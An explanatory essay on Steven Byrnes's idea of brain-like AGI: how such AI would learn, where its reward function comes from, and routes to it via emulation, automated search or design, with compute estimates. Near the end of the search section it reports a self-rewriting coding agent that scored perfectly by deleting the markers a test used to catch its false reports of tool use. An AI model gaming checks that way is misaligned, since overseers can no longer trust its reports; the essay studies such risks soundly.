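# Brain-like AGI: planning for AI that learns the way the human brain does

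## What brain-like AGI means

Brain-like AGI is hypothetical AI that would learn and reason in broadly the way the human brain does. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can solve unfamiliar problems and complete long projects without help, as people and groups of people can. Nobody fully knows how to build a brain-like AGI. The idea comes up mainly in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophes, because a machine could have the brain's capacity to learn without a human's concern for other people.

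Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, has developed this scenario in the most detail. According to his research page, *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he has studied AGI safety since 2019 and now works at the nonprofit Astera Institute. He explains the idea mainly in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he was still revising in 2026.

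In the first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), Byrnes describes a scenario in which researchers write code with the same ingredients in the brain that make humans intelligent. They might reverse-engineer the brain, or they might find the same techniques through trial and error in machine learning, without studying neuroscience. Byrnes calls the result brain-like either way, because he classifies systems by how they work, regardless of how their makers came up with them. A team could therefore build a brain-like AGI without intending to, or even noticing the resemblance.

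People disagree widely about how capable an AI must be to count as "AGI". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* that existing systems already qualify by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Byrnes uses the term for something more demanding. His example, in *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* (2026), is an AI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. In January 2026 he judged that existing AI fell far short of this. He points out that humans manage such projects without a smarter species assigning the tasks and keeping the work on track.

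He says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line between AGI and lesser AI runs. Brain-like algorithms fall on the AGI side because he defines them as capable of every intelligent thing that people and whole societies do. This definition leaves open whether, and when, anyone will find their ingredients.

### The premise that there is something to copy

All of this assumes that the brain works by a procedure that other hardware could also carry out. Byrnes defends this assumption in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026), where he compares the brain with a mechanical adder, a device whose moving parts perform binary addition. The adder is a machine that runs one algorithm, or procedure for processing information, and it makes no sense to ask which part of it is hardware and which is software. In his view, the brain is the same general kind of machine, but its algorithm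 is vastly more complicated and scientists have not yet identified it.

Byrnes illustrates the claim with a thought experiment. By his count, only about 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system handle physical input and output, most of them in the retina. Suppose a surgeon removed the other 99.8% and connected the remainder by radio to an outside computer. Byrnes claims the patient would be just as competent as before if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program. Nobody could do the same with a stomach, because no computer can produce stomach acid.

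A commenter on the post objected that this proves little. If the brain used a procedure that an ordinary computer could reproduce only with 100,000 times the resources, the thought experiment would have the same result. The objection seems right. Byrnes's argument supports the view that a computer could run the brain's algorithm in principle, but it doesn't indicate how large the computer would have to be.

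### Some terms from machine learning

The most important algorithm here is a learning algorithm, the rules by which a system changes with experience. Applying those rules produces a trained model. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, shows the difference. Its makers wrote rules for choosing a move and for adjusting many internal numbers, called weights, based on how games turned out. Those rules contain no chess strategy, which is in the weights after the program has played perhaps a million games against itself. As Byrnes notes in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, the same learning algorithm can become very good at either chess or Go.

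Brain-like AGI would use a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. It would not start with any particular person's knowledge, unlike a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of one person's brain, including their memories and personality.

AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. The reward function scores the results. In chess, it gives a point for a win and takes one away for a loss. All purposeful behavior in the system depends on this function. Byrnes observes that if a programmer set the reward function of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to always return zero, the program would produce random outputs forever. MuZero also learns a model of how its game works and uses it to plan ahead, an approach called model-based RL. Byrnes's series is based on the claim that the human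 brain runs a form of model-based RL that nobody has yet invented for computers. In this account, innate drives, such as the badness of pain and the goodness of eating when hungry, serve as the reward function.

Imitation learning works without reward. Training adjusts the system's weights until it would do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a neural network that learns to predict each next move of another program playing the Atari game Breakout. That other program got better by playing the game itself, without a player to copy.

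Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out by learning to imitate text. Given the words "the capital of France is", training adjusts the model's weights to make "Paris" a more likely continuation, and developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in this first stage. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL). In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* applies his comparison to LLMs, with text prediction as the cake, the instruction examples as the icing and RL as the cherry.

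Companies have since come to use much more RL, and now train their leading models with large amounts of it. But Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that LLMs still get most of their abilities from imitation. This is one of his reasons for doubting that they will reach AGI.

The last term is continual learning, which means lasting change in what a system knows and can do while it is in use. Most chatbots lack it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a user who explains something to a language model in one conversation and finds it gone in the next. For Byrnes, continual learning involves more than remembering. He asks readers to imagine a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert in some field over twenty years. Even the best system of notes could not replace those twenty years, because the expert has acquired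 new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones.

One commenter found this too restrictive, arguing that a system that keeps adding usable knowledge to a database is learning, whatever the means. Byrnes replied by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asked to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man would look up a fact about pulsed lasers and have to ask what a laser is. The disagreement is partly about the word "learning", which the commenter used in an ordinary sense. But a brain-like AGI would learn continually in Byrnes's stronger sense, for as long as it ran.

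### Three classes of AGI

Byrnes sorts possible future AGIs into three classes: brain-like AGI, "prosaic" AGI, and "other". Prosaic AGI would work much like today's leading AI systems, which are LLMs. The "other" class covers AGIs that resemble neither the brain nor those systems. A neural network could belong to any of the three classes, because the classification depends on how the whole system learns and acts.

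Byrnes draws an analogy with flight in 1870. Balloons were the working technology, and birds showed that something heavier than air could fly under its own power, though no engineer had yet managed it with a person on board. Someone who considered only the leading machines of the time would have prepared for larger and better balloons. The airplanes that came a generation later had wings, as birds do, but engineers could leave out the feathers and the flapping because neither was essential to staying in the air. We know how flight developed, but we don't yet know how AGI will. The analogy is a reason to keep the brain in view as a working example, but it doesn't show how likely each of the three classes is to arrive first.

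Byrnes leaves much of the brain out of his definition. Real neurons signal to each other in brief electrical spikes, but a brain-like AGI could do without spikes if its code did the same job at a higher level. It could also do without counterparts to some brain regions, since people can lack a whole brain structure and still be intelligent. *Two subsystems* mentions a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions but still has general intelligence.

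The exclusion of a body is more contentious, because neuroscientists still argue over whether intelligence depends on having one. Byrnes takes a middle position. He expects that an AGI will need to be able to take some actions, even if only opening a chosen book to a chosen passage, but he doubts that it needs limbs. He cites Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet. The example is not quite decisive, since Nolan's brain still received signals from his body, including sensations and hunger. Byrnes's stronger reply is that if some aspect of embodiment turns out to matter, programmers can supply it, whether as a virtual body, a robot or a simulated hormone.

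He sets consciousness aside. An AGI could count as brain-like whether or not it felt anything, and a plan that harmed people would harm them either way.

### Why "brain-like" does not mean "human-like"

Byrnes also leaves out human motives. The name "brain-like" is most likely to mislead readers on this point, because it describes how the system learns, not its motives.

Byrnes argues that the cortex runs vaguely similar learning algorithms in squirrels and humans, yet squirrels get good at burying nuts and humans at winning the esteem of their peers. He thinks this is mainly because a separate, much smaller part of the brain sends the cortex different rewards in the two species. Programmers who built a brain-like AGI would have to write something to fill that role. The source code would have a "reward function slot", in the words of the series introduction, and they could put anything they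 liked into it.

Developers might want to give an AGI human kindness. But nobody yet knows how the brain implements the drives behind sympathy or guilt, and Byrnes thinks people can build an AGI without finding out. Other drives are easy to write, including some that no animal has ever had. Byrnes's usual example is a drive to increase the balance of a certain bank account. A system with this drive could learn about the world exactly as a child does and still act for reasons unlike any child's.

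Byrnes argues that intelligence does not necessarily bring decency with it. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he says he has known very well. They understood science, language and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also correctly answer questions about what is honorable or just, but the answers did not motivate them. If an AI could do everything such a person can do, he argues, everyone would call it AGI.

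A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence. Byrnes also grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, so they are not an example of a mind with no social drives. But his point requires only that someone can lack the usual drives toward sympathy and fairness and still be able to understand and plan, and a few clear cases give that considerable support.

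### A threat to study

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI because he thinks it could be very dangerous, and he does not promote it. In the first post, he likens himself to someone who works on earthquake safety rather than a rocket enthusiast who wants to see the rocket fly. People who work on earthquake safety study the ground and strengthen buildings because an earthquake may come whether or not anyone wants it.

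He made the same point more formally in a 2023 talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, saying that people should make contingency plans for any plausible path to AGI, or any plausible "threat model", the term he preferred. He added that he thought brain-like AGI very likely, but would not argue for that in the talk. A listener could reject the forecast and still accept the advice, since a plan for a dangerous event can be worth making even when its probability is fairly low.

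The comparison with earthquakes breaks down in one place. Understanding earthquakes can't bring one nearer, but a scientist who worked out how the cortex learns and published the answer would give other people part of what they need to build brain-like AGI. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* centers on a different question, to which Byrnes says no one knows the answer: what programmers should write into the reward function, and what else they should arrange, so that the resulting AGI would care whether its makers and everyone else live or die.

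## Routes from biology to AI, up to 2021

The idea of building a machine that learns as a child does is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he also introduced the conversational test now called the Turing test. He first considered programming an adult mind directly. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass the test, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, and Turing wanted a faster method.

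Alan Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then programmers would have little to write. In today's terms, the child program is a learning algorithm and the educated adult is a trained model.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right on the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. But he thought the experimenter would be quicker than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change that would help.

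Turing also discussed teaching by reward and punishment, which he had tried on a simple machine with limited success. He saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

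This left open where a good child program would come from. People have since pursued three routes: copying an existing brain in such detail that the copy needs no childhood, having a computer search for a learning algorithm, and working out and writing a learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come from the third route.

### Copying a brain

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, with three steps: scan a brain, interpret the scan, and simulate what it contains.

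To scan a brain, technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces and image each piece, matching the nerve fibers across each cut. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers, since the thinnest fibers are about 50 nanometers across. Software would then trace every cell through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other), identify the types of cell and estimate how strongly each part affects its neighbors. Finally, a computer would update all these parts from moment to moment, while a simulated body and surroundings supplied the brain with input.

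Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that experimenters could emulate a brain using a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, without anyone understanding how the brain thinks or why a given patch of cortex is wired as it is. They grant that some understanding is necessary in practice, to decide which data matter and to test the result.

The plan also depends on scale separation, the assumption that an emulation can ignore everything in the brain below a certain level of detail. Engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom in it, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones. Most workshop participants guessed that the cutoff for the brain lies somewhere between the electrical spikes of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

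Brain mapping has advanced considerably since 2008, but only for small brains and small pieces of larger ones. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has roughly a million times the volume of that piece of cortex.

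Simulations can be larger than maps because they do not have to match any one animal. Late in 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They combined data from many mice, so they modeled a typical cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual is much higher, since the copy must keep most of the original's memories and skills. According to the emulation nonprofit Carboncopies, a group is now updating Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

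The 2008 roadmap lists AI among the fields that could use partial results from emulation research, and presents this as a benefit. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had come to see it as a danger. He worried that research aimed at emulation would first produce what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a whole person. An emulation of a kind person would presumably be kind, but a machine that copied only the cortex's way of learning might not be. Byrnes later developed a very similar scenario, which emulation research could bring about by accident.

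### Searching for the learner

If nobody can design Turing's child program, a computer could search for it. The search needs two nested processes. In the inner process, a candidate learning algorithm spends a lifetime learning in some environment. In the outer process, another program scores the candidates, alters them and runs them again. Natural selection did something similar with animals and eventually produced the human brain.

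The computer scientist Jeff Clune argues for this route in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". He contrasts these algorithms with the "manual" path, on which researchers invent the ingredients of intelligence one at a time and then combine them. He lists dozens of candidate ingredients and doubts that anyone knows how many are missing. He thinks combining them might take something like an Apollo program, because a part that works well with some parts can fail with others.

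His main evidence is the history of machine learning, especially computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train entire systems, which did better than the hand-designed ones. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in the machinery of learning too. He adds that evolution is already proof that a simple search can produce general intelligence, given enough time.

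Clune wants to automate three things, including a network's architecture (how its parts connect) and its learning algorithm. In one line of work, he and his colleagues used an outer search to train networks in which some neurons could turn learning on or off elsewhere in the network. These networks could learn new tasks without overwriting old ones, and a later version handled 600 tasks in a row.

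Clune thinks the remaining task, automatically generating environments to learn in, is the hardest to automate. A program that plays Go against itself forever will never learn to drive or write poetry, because its world contains only Go. A search also can't simply select for intelligence. In an example Clune borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who bred bacteria for their scores on IQ tests would get nowhere, because every bacterium would score the same. Clune suggests favoring environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current learners, so that there is always some progress to reward.

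Clune thought this route was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was very unsure. He conceded that the manual route needs less computing power, and that his own needs more than was then available.

He also described a "mimic path", which tries to rebuild animal brains in as much detail as possible. He considered it unlikely to be the fastest path, because it gives up the efficiency of abstraction. He placed work that takes general principles from neuroscience and implements them in any convenient way in the manual path. Brain-like AGI would usually belong there too, since people could write its learning algorithm by hand.

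### How much computing the brain and evolution used

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quantified these comparisons to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and estimated that amount in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

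One answer counts only a single lifetime. Cotra's rough figure for a human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI, a research group that summarized her report in *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, she counted the years from birth to age 32, which come to about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra adjusted this number upward because she thought that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that such a low figure would imply that companies could already have trained transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, her inputs suggested 10^27 FLOP, and her final median was 10^28. Published "lifetime" figures usually differ because some are from before this adjustment and others are from after it.

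The other answer counts every animal brain since neurons first appeared. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She took evolutionary history to have lasted about 10^16 seconds. For the animals alive at any one time, she assumed 10^21 creatures, each with about the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second:

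10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The worms matter because there are so many of them. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the 10^25 from the worms. Humans have also numbered in the billions for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. Scott Alexander gives the total as 10^45 FLOP in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but Cotra's inputs multiply to 10^41.

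Before adjustments, the evolutionary total is 10^17 times the computation in one human lifetime (10^41 versus 10^24). A computer that could perform a lifetime's computation in a day would need about 270 trillion years to perform the evolutionary total.

Both estimates are uncertain. Sempere objects that the evolutionary estimate counts the computation done by neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the world that stimulated them. A program that learns Go, for example, has to compute the state of the board as well as the player's next move. He couldn't say how much this adds. The video game *Minecraft* runs on an ordinary computer, but a detailed simulation of the atmosphere alone takes a supercomputer, and nobody knows how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Cotra's estimate is also likely to err in the other direction, because it assumes that our search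 methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. Clune expects that researchers could reduce the computation by many factors of ten by working out which features of evolution mattered.

The lifetime figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI notes that Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the unadjusted lifetime sum, and PaLM was not AGI. This shows only that a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with PaLM's learning algorithm, so it doesn't refute the sum. An infant also starts with whatever evolution put into its brain, and on one view this amounts to a long pretraining of the cortex. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is uncertain too. Byrnes later argued that a single graphics card might be enough to run a brain-like AGI.

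Cotra gave the evolutionary estimate a weight of 10% and the lifetime estimate 5%. Most of the rest went to estimates based on the neural networks of 2020, and the combined forecast had a median around 2050, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Crossing the gap between the lifetime and evolutionary estimates would take about 31 years at the lower rate but about 17 at the higher rate, if growth that fast could continue. The upper limit of 10^41 FLOP could therefore be reached sooner than it seems, but someone who already had the brain's learning algorithm would not need to wait for that much computing power.

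### Two analogies with evolution

Cotra and Clune compared training an AI to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes argued that evolution is better compared to people writing code.

The comparison he rejects was common among people who worried about AGI, and he found its most explicit version in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how goals can arise inside trained models. Today's developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that improves the network's score. The comparison likens gradient descent to natural selection and the trained network to the brain. Since evolution produced a brain that learns for itself, training might produce a network with its own learning algorithm, which no programmer wrote or understands.

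Byrnes instead compares the human genome to source code, since both hold instructions for building a learner. In his analogy, a person's life corresponds to the training run, the adult to the trained model, and natural selection to the engineers.

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If code is like the genome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Gradient descent or another automated search | Engineers who write and test code |
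| The brain's learning algorithm | Something inside the trained model | The learning algorithm in the source code |
| Learning during a lifetime | The trained model at work | Training, which may never stop |
| Innate drives | Whatever the search happened to build in | A reward function that engineers write |

The bottom row matters most for safety. If training is like evolution, developers choose only the outer score. The search produces any drives inside the resulting mind, mixed up with everything else in it, and those drives may differ from what the score measured. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, yet people use contraception. Similarly, a network could do well in training because of its own drives and then pursue something other than what the score measured.

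If code is like the genome, engineers write the drives themselves, and anyone can read them in the code. But the engineers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want, much as a taste for sweetness, which served our ancestors well by leading them to fruit, now also leads us to soft drinks. The learner may also develop goals that aren't in its reward function, because its goals form through experience. Byrnes expected very hard problems of this kind in both cases, and said he had no idea which would be easier to make safe. He wanted people to prepare for whichever was more likely.

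The choice of analogy also affects other arguments. Some people argue that evolution worked slowly for hundreds of millions of years until it produced humans, whose abilities then grew rapidly within a few thousand. They expect AI training to produce a similar jump, which they call a "sharp left turn". *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes this argument. One of Cotra's estimates assumes that an AI would need about as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes. That makes sense if training is like evolution, but on Byrnes's analogy it equates the size of a program with the size of what the program learns.

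### Byrnes's case for human design

Byrnes argued only against a scenario in which an automated search does the main design work, people can't tell how the resulting algorithm learns, and that algorithm can go on learning without the search. He compared the last condition to a person's ability to answer a hard question without first raising a few generations of descendants. He did not object to a search that only tunes some settings in an algorithm people wrote. He also thought an AGI would probably learn continually.

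Byrnes argued partly from precedent. Engineers designed flying machines rather than evolving them, and by his account people had written every well-known learning algorithm themselves. A commenter replied that machine learning, unlike aviation, already depends on enormous automated searches, so precedents from other fields count for little. Byrnes conceded some of this.

He also argues that automated search works best when the thing to find takes little compute to run but is very complicated. For example, a program that recognizes trucks in photographs runs in an instant but has to capture countless details about trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and tend to rest on fairly simple principles, such as the principle that things seen before will probably turn up again.

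Byrnes's strongest argument is based on how long each trial takes. Suppose each candidate must start with no knowledge and learn about the world before the search can judge it. A human needs many years to form a common-sense picture of the world, and Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months. On any reasonable schedule, the search would then get only a few dozen bits of information, far too little to specify a new learning algorithm from scratch. Turing had the same worry about a child learning a poem, though here it applies to the designer instead of the pupil. Programmers in that position would look into each failure to work out what to change, as Turing expected his experimenter to do.

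The search could avoid this delay by producing a mind that already knows a great deal when it starts and can also keep learning. Byrnes calls this possibility the weakest link in his argument, though he doubts it would work. The more a model knows at the start, the less the ability to learn helps it during training. This problem didn't arise in human evolution because the genome, at less than a gigabyte, is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. The search would also have to solve the central problem twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the model.

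His last argument is about speed. If a network needs a memory and its programmers did not know that, training may build one out of matrix multiplications, which would run far more slowly than the memory chip in the same computer. Neither Byrnes nor a commenter who disagreed with him had measurements. Byrnes expected a slowdown of several factors of ten, while the commenter expected much less than a factor of ten, since programmers can choose an architecture that suits the hardware.

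Other commenters offered counterexamples, including a 2021 evolutionary search for RL algorithms by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, which arrived at the well-known method of temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that the researchers had set up the search so that this method was among the options. He calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits, while people supplied thousands of lines of code around it. His answer seems fair for this case.

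GPT-3 was a harder case for Byrnes. It could read an article it had never seen and then answer questions about it, so in some sense gradient descent had already produced a learner that nobody designed. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 could not keep building on what it read, if only because it could take in a limited amount of text at a time. One commenter suggested extrapolating to longer texts, and later progress supports that suggestion. By 2026 language models could carry out tasks that take people hours, while their weights stayed fixed. Researchers still dispute whether this sort of learning can grow without limit, but Byrnes's argument is weaker than it was in 2021.

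### When a language model does the searching

Byrnes was comparing human engineers with a search with no prior knowledge of its target. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, falls between the two. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of its results sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%.

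This weakens Byrnes's argument about information. A blind search learns only from its scores, but a language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing about algorithms, so its first guess may contain most of a good design. The scores are then needed only to choose among sensible guesses. His argument about speed also hardly applies, because the result is ordinary code that can use a computer's memory as any other program does.

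The time and computation each trial takes still matter. AlphaEvolve needs tests that return a score automatically, and preferably quickly. A learner whose quality only became clear after months would be as hard for a language model to improve as for a human researcher. However, language models have the advantage that Turing's experimenter had over natural selection. Like human researchers, they can try ideas on small systems first and read the logs when something fails.

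Blind search has improved too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that an automated search had found a learning rule that beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. The rule is a neural network, so people can't read it as they would a formula. In 2021 Byrnes said that, as far as he knew, such searches had not produced leading results. That is no longer true, although people still designed the agents that used the rule, and the games supplied the rewards.

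On balance, search by language models fits the comparison between code and genome better than the comparison between training and evolution. The search produces a learning algorithm in source code, with a separate reward function that people can inspect. But the assumption that a person wrote or understands the code is now weaker. A language model could also write the reward function, and would then be choosing the AGI's drives to raise a score that people had set for the search. Unintended goals could come from either the score or the reward function.

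Researchers have already observed the risk at the level of the search. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps versions that do well on tests. In one experiment they tried to stop it from falsely reporting that it had used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these false reports.

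## Why building a brain-like learner may not require understanding the brain, 2020 to 2022

Byrnes thinks that building an AGI requires far less understanding of the human brain than neuroscientists are seeking. Many of them expect that understanding the brain will take centuries, and he thinks they may be right, but he doesn't think writing a brain-like learning algorithm must take as long. He first argued this in June 2020, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, and extended the argument in his 2022 series. The full argument has three steps: a learning algorithm is simpler than the model it produces, an algorithm is simpler than the biology that carries it out, and general intelligence does not need the whole brain.

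### A smaller task than explaining the brain

Byrnes illustrates the first step with an image classifier, a neural network that labels photographs. Many programmers can train one, but nobody can explain, step by step, how the hundred million numbers in the trained network identify a fish. In May 2022, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he wrote that understanding the brain well enough to make brain-like AGI is like knowing how to train such a network.

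An adult has had about a billion seconds to learn, so much of what makes an adult brain hard to explain is learned content. Engineers would not have to copy that content, because their machine would learn its own. Byrnes also doubts that the learning algorithm could be an elaborate collection of special tricks, because humans invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything our ancestors dealt with. He can see how a learner could develop quantum mechanics using a general principle such as "things are often composed of other things", but not using thousands of tricks for surviving on the savanna.

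The second step, about biology, was the main subject of the 2020 post. Evolution can use any physical effect that helps. Byrnes compares this with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, but partly through stray electrical effects, and it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons have even more side effects that evolution can exploit.

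Byrnes's biological example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in the digestive system of lobsters and crabs. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it works. Yet it just produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a line of code. Byrnes generalizes from this, claiming that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write their own code to do it. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument from artificial ears, which let hundreds of thousands of people hear without reproducing most of the ear's physics.

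Byrnes is most confident of this claim for the cortex and much less confident of it for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places our instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situations and hurt them in 499 others, in which case there would be no neat explanation of its purpose.

This led Byrnes to suggest that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. A commenter objected that he was comparing a few human abilities with everything the worm's neurons do. He agreed that the human nervous system is obviously harder to understand in a like-for-like comparison, but explained that "human intelligence" refers to a known set of abilities, while nobody has a list of everything that helps a worm survive.

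The lobster example is limited, though, because researchers already knew that the neurons produce a rhythm, so they knew what the replacement code had to do. Nobody can yet describe the cortex's job precisely enough to program it. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, from the software research company Galois, treats this as the main obstacle. Neuroscientists know single neurons in detail and have broad maps of which regions do what, but they have few theories of how the circuits in between produce language or reasoning. Byrnes gives good reasons to think that such a theory would be much shorter than a full account of the brain, but those reasons don't show how long it will take to find. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series, he allows for anything from five years to a hundred.

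Galois also lists biological details that artificial networks leave out, including the dozens of types of neuron in a single region and the glial cells that surround neurons and seem to take part in learning. In 2020, Byrnes had written that he expected removing glial cells to disrupt many of the brain's computations, simply because evolution uses whatever is available. But he guessed that if glial cells had never existed, a circuit would have evolved to do the same job without them. He said he knew almost nothing about glial cells and was speculating.

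Finally, an AGI could do without much of the brain. Some part of the brainstem encodes which muscles to contract, and in what order, to vomit, and no AGI needs that. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head, contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one, and some of them live independently and hold down jobs. Others are born without one of the two halves of the cortex.

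People without a cerebellum usually have trouble with movement and speech, and many develop slowly. If a part is missing as the brain develops, other parts may also take over its work. So these cases show that general intelligence can develop without a cerebellum, but they don't show that the cerebellum contributes nothing to it in other people. They also don't show which of the remaining parts are essential.

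### What learning from scratch means

Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it starts life without useful content. If this is true, engineers would have no such content to copy, which would strengthen his argument. A system learns from scratch if its initial outputs help no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. A neural network that begins with random weights fits this definition, as does a blank flash drive, which holds no useful information until someone stores some on it.

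Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum beneath it make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum about another 10%. He counts the hippocampus and part of the amygdala as cortex. Most of the rest is the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he calls the Steering Subsystem and which he thinks is useful from birth.

Under this hypothesis, the genes still have to supply rules for learning, rules for turning what the cortex has learned into action, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns, so the cortex is not a blank slate. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts there are that many.

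Learning from scratch also doesn't have to mean learning from other people or from the surroundings. Suppose a bird is born able to recognize a good song but not to sing one. It could learn to sing by trial and error, comparing its attempts with its innate standard. Most people would call the resulting song innate, even though the bird had to learn to sing it.

Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, the neuroscientists' word for lasting changes in the brain triggered by particular conditions. Every learning algorithm needs plasticity, but so do much simpler mechanisms. In the mouse hypothalamus, winning fights strengthens a connection that makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes likens this to a counter in a computer program, which may hold only one number. A learning algorithm can adjust thousands or millions of numbers and usually learns more if it has more of them, while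 a counter doesn't benefit from being larger. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus have many such counters but little or no learning from scratch.

### Evidence from the cortex and the genome

Adults use the cortex to see, hear, speak, plan and move, yet its tissue looks broadly similar everywhere. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex runs much the same procedure. Byrnes thinks this is basically right, and that a scientist who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the rest. If so, learning would explain how similar tissue does such different jobs, just as the same kind of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music.

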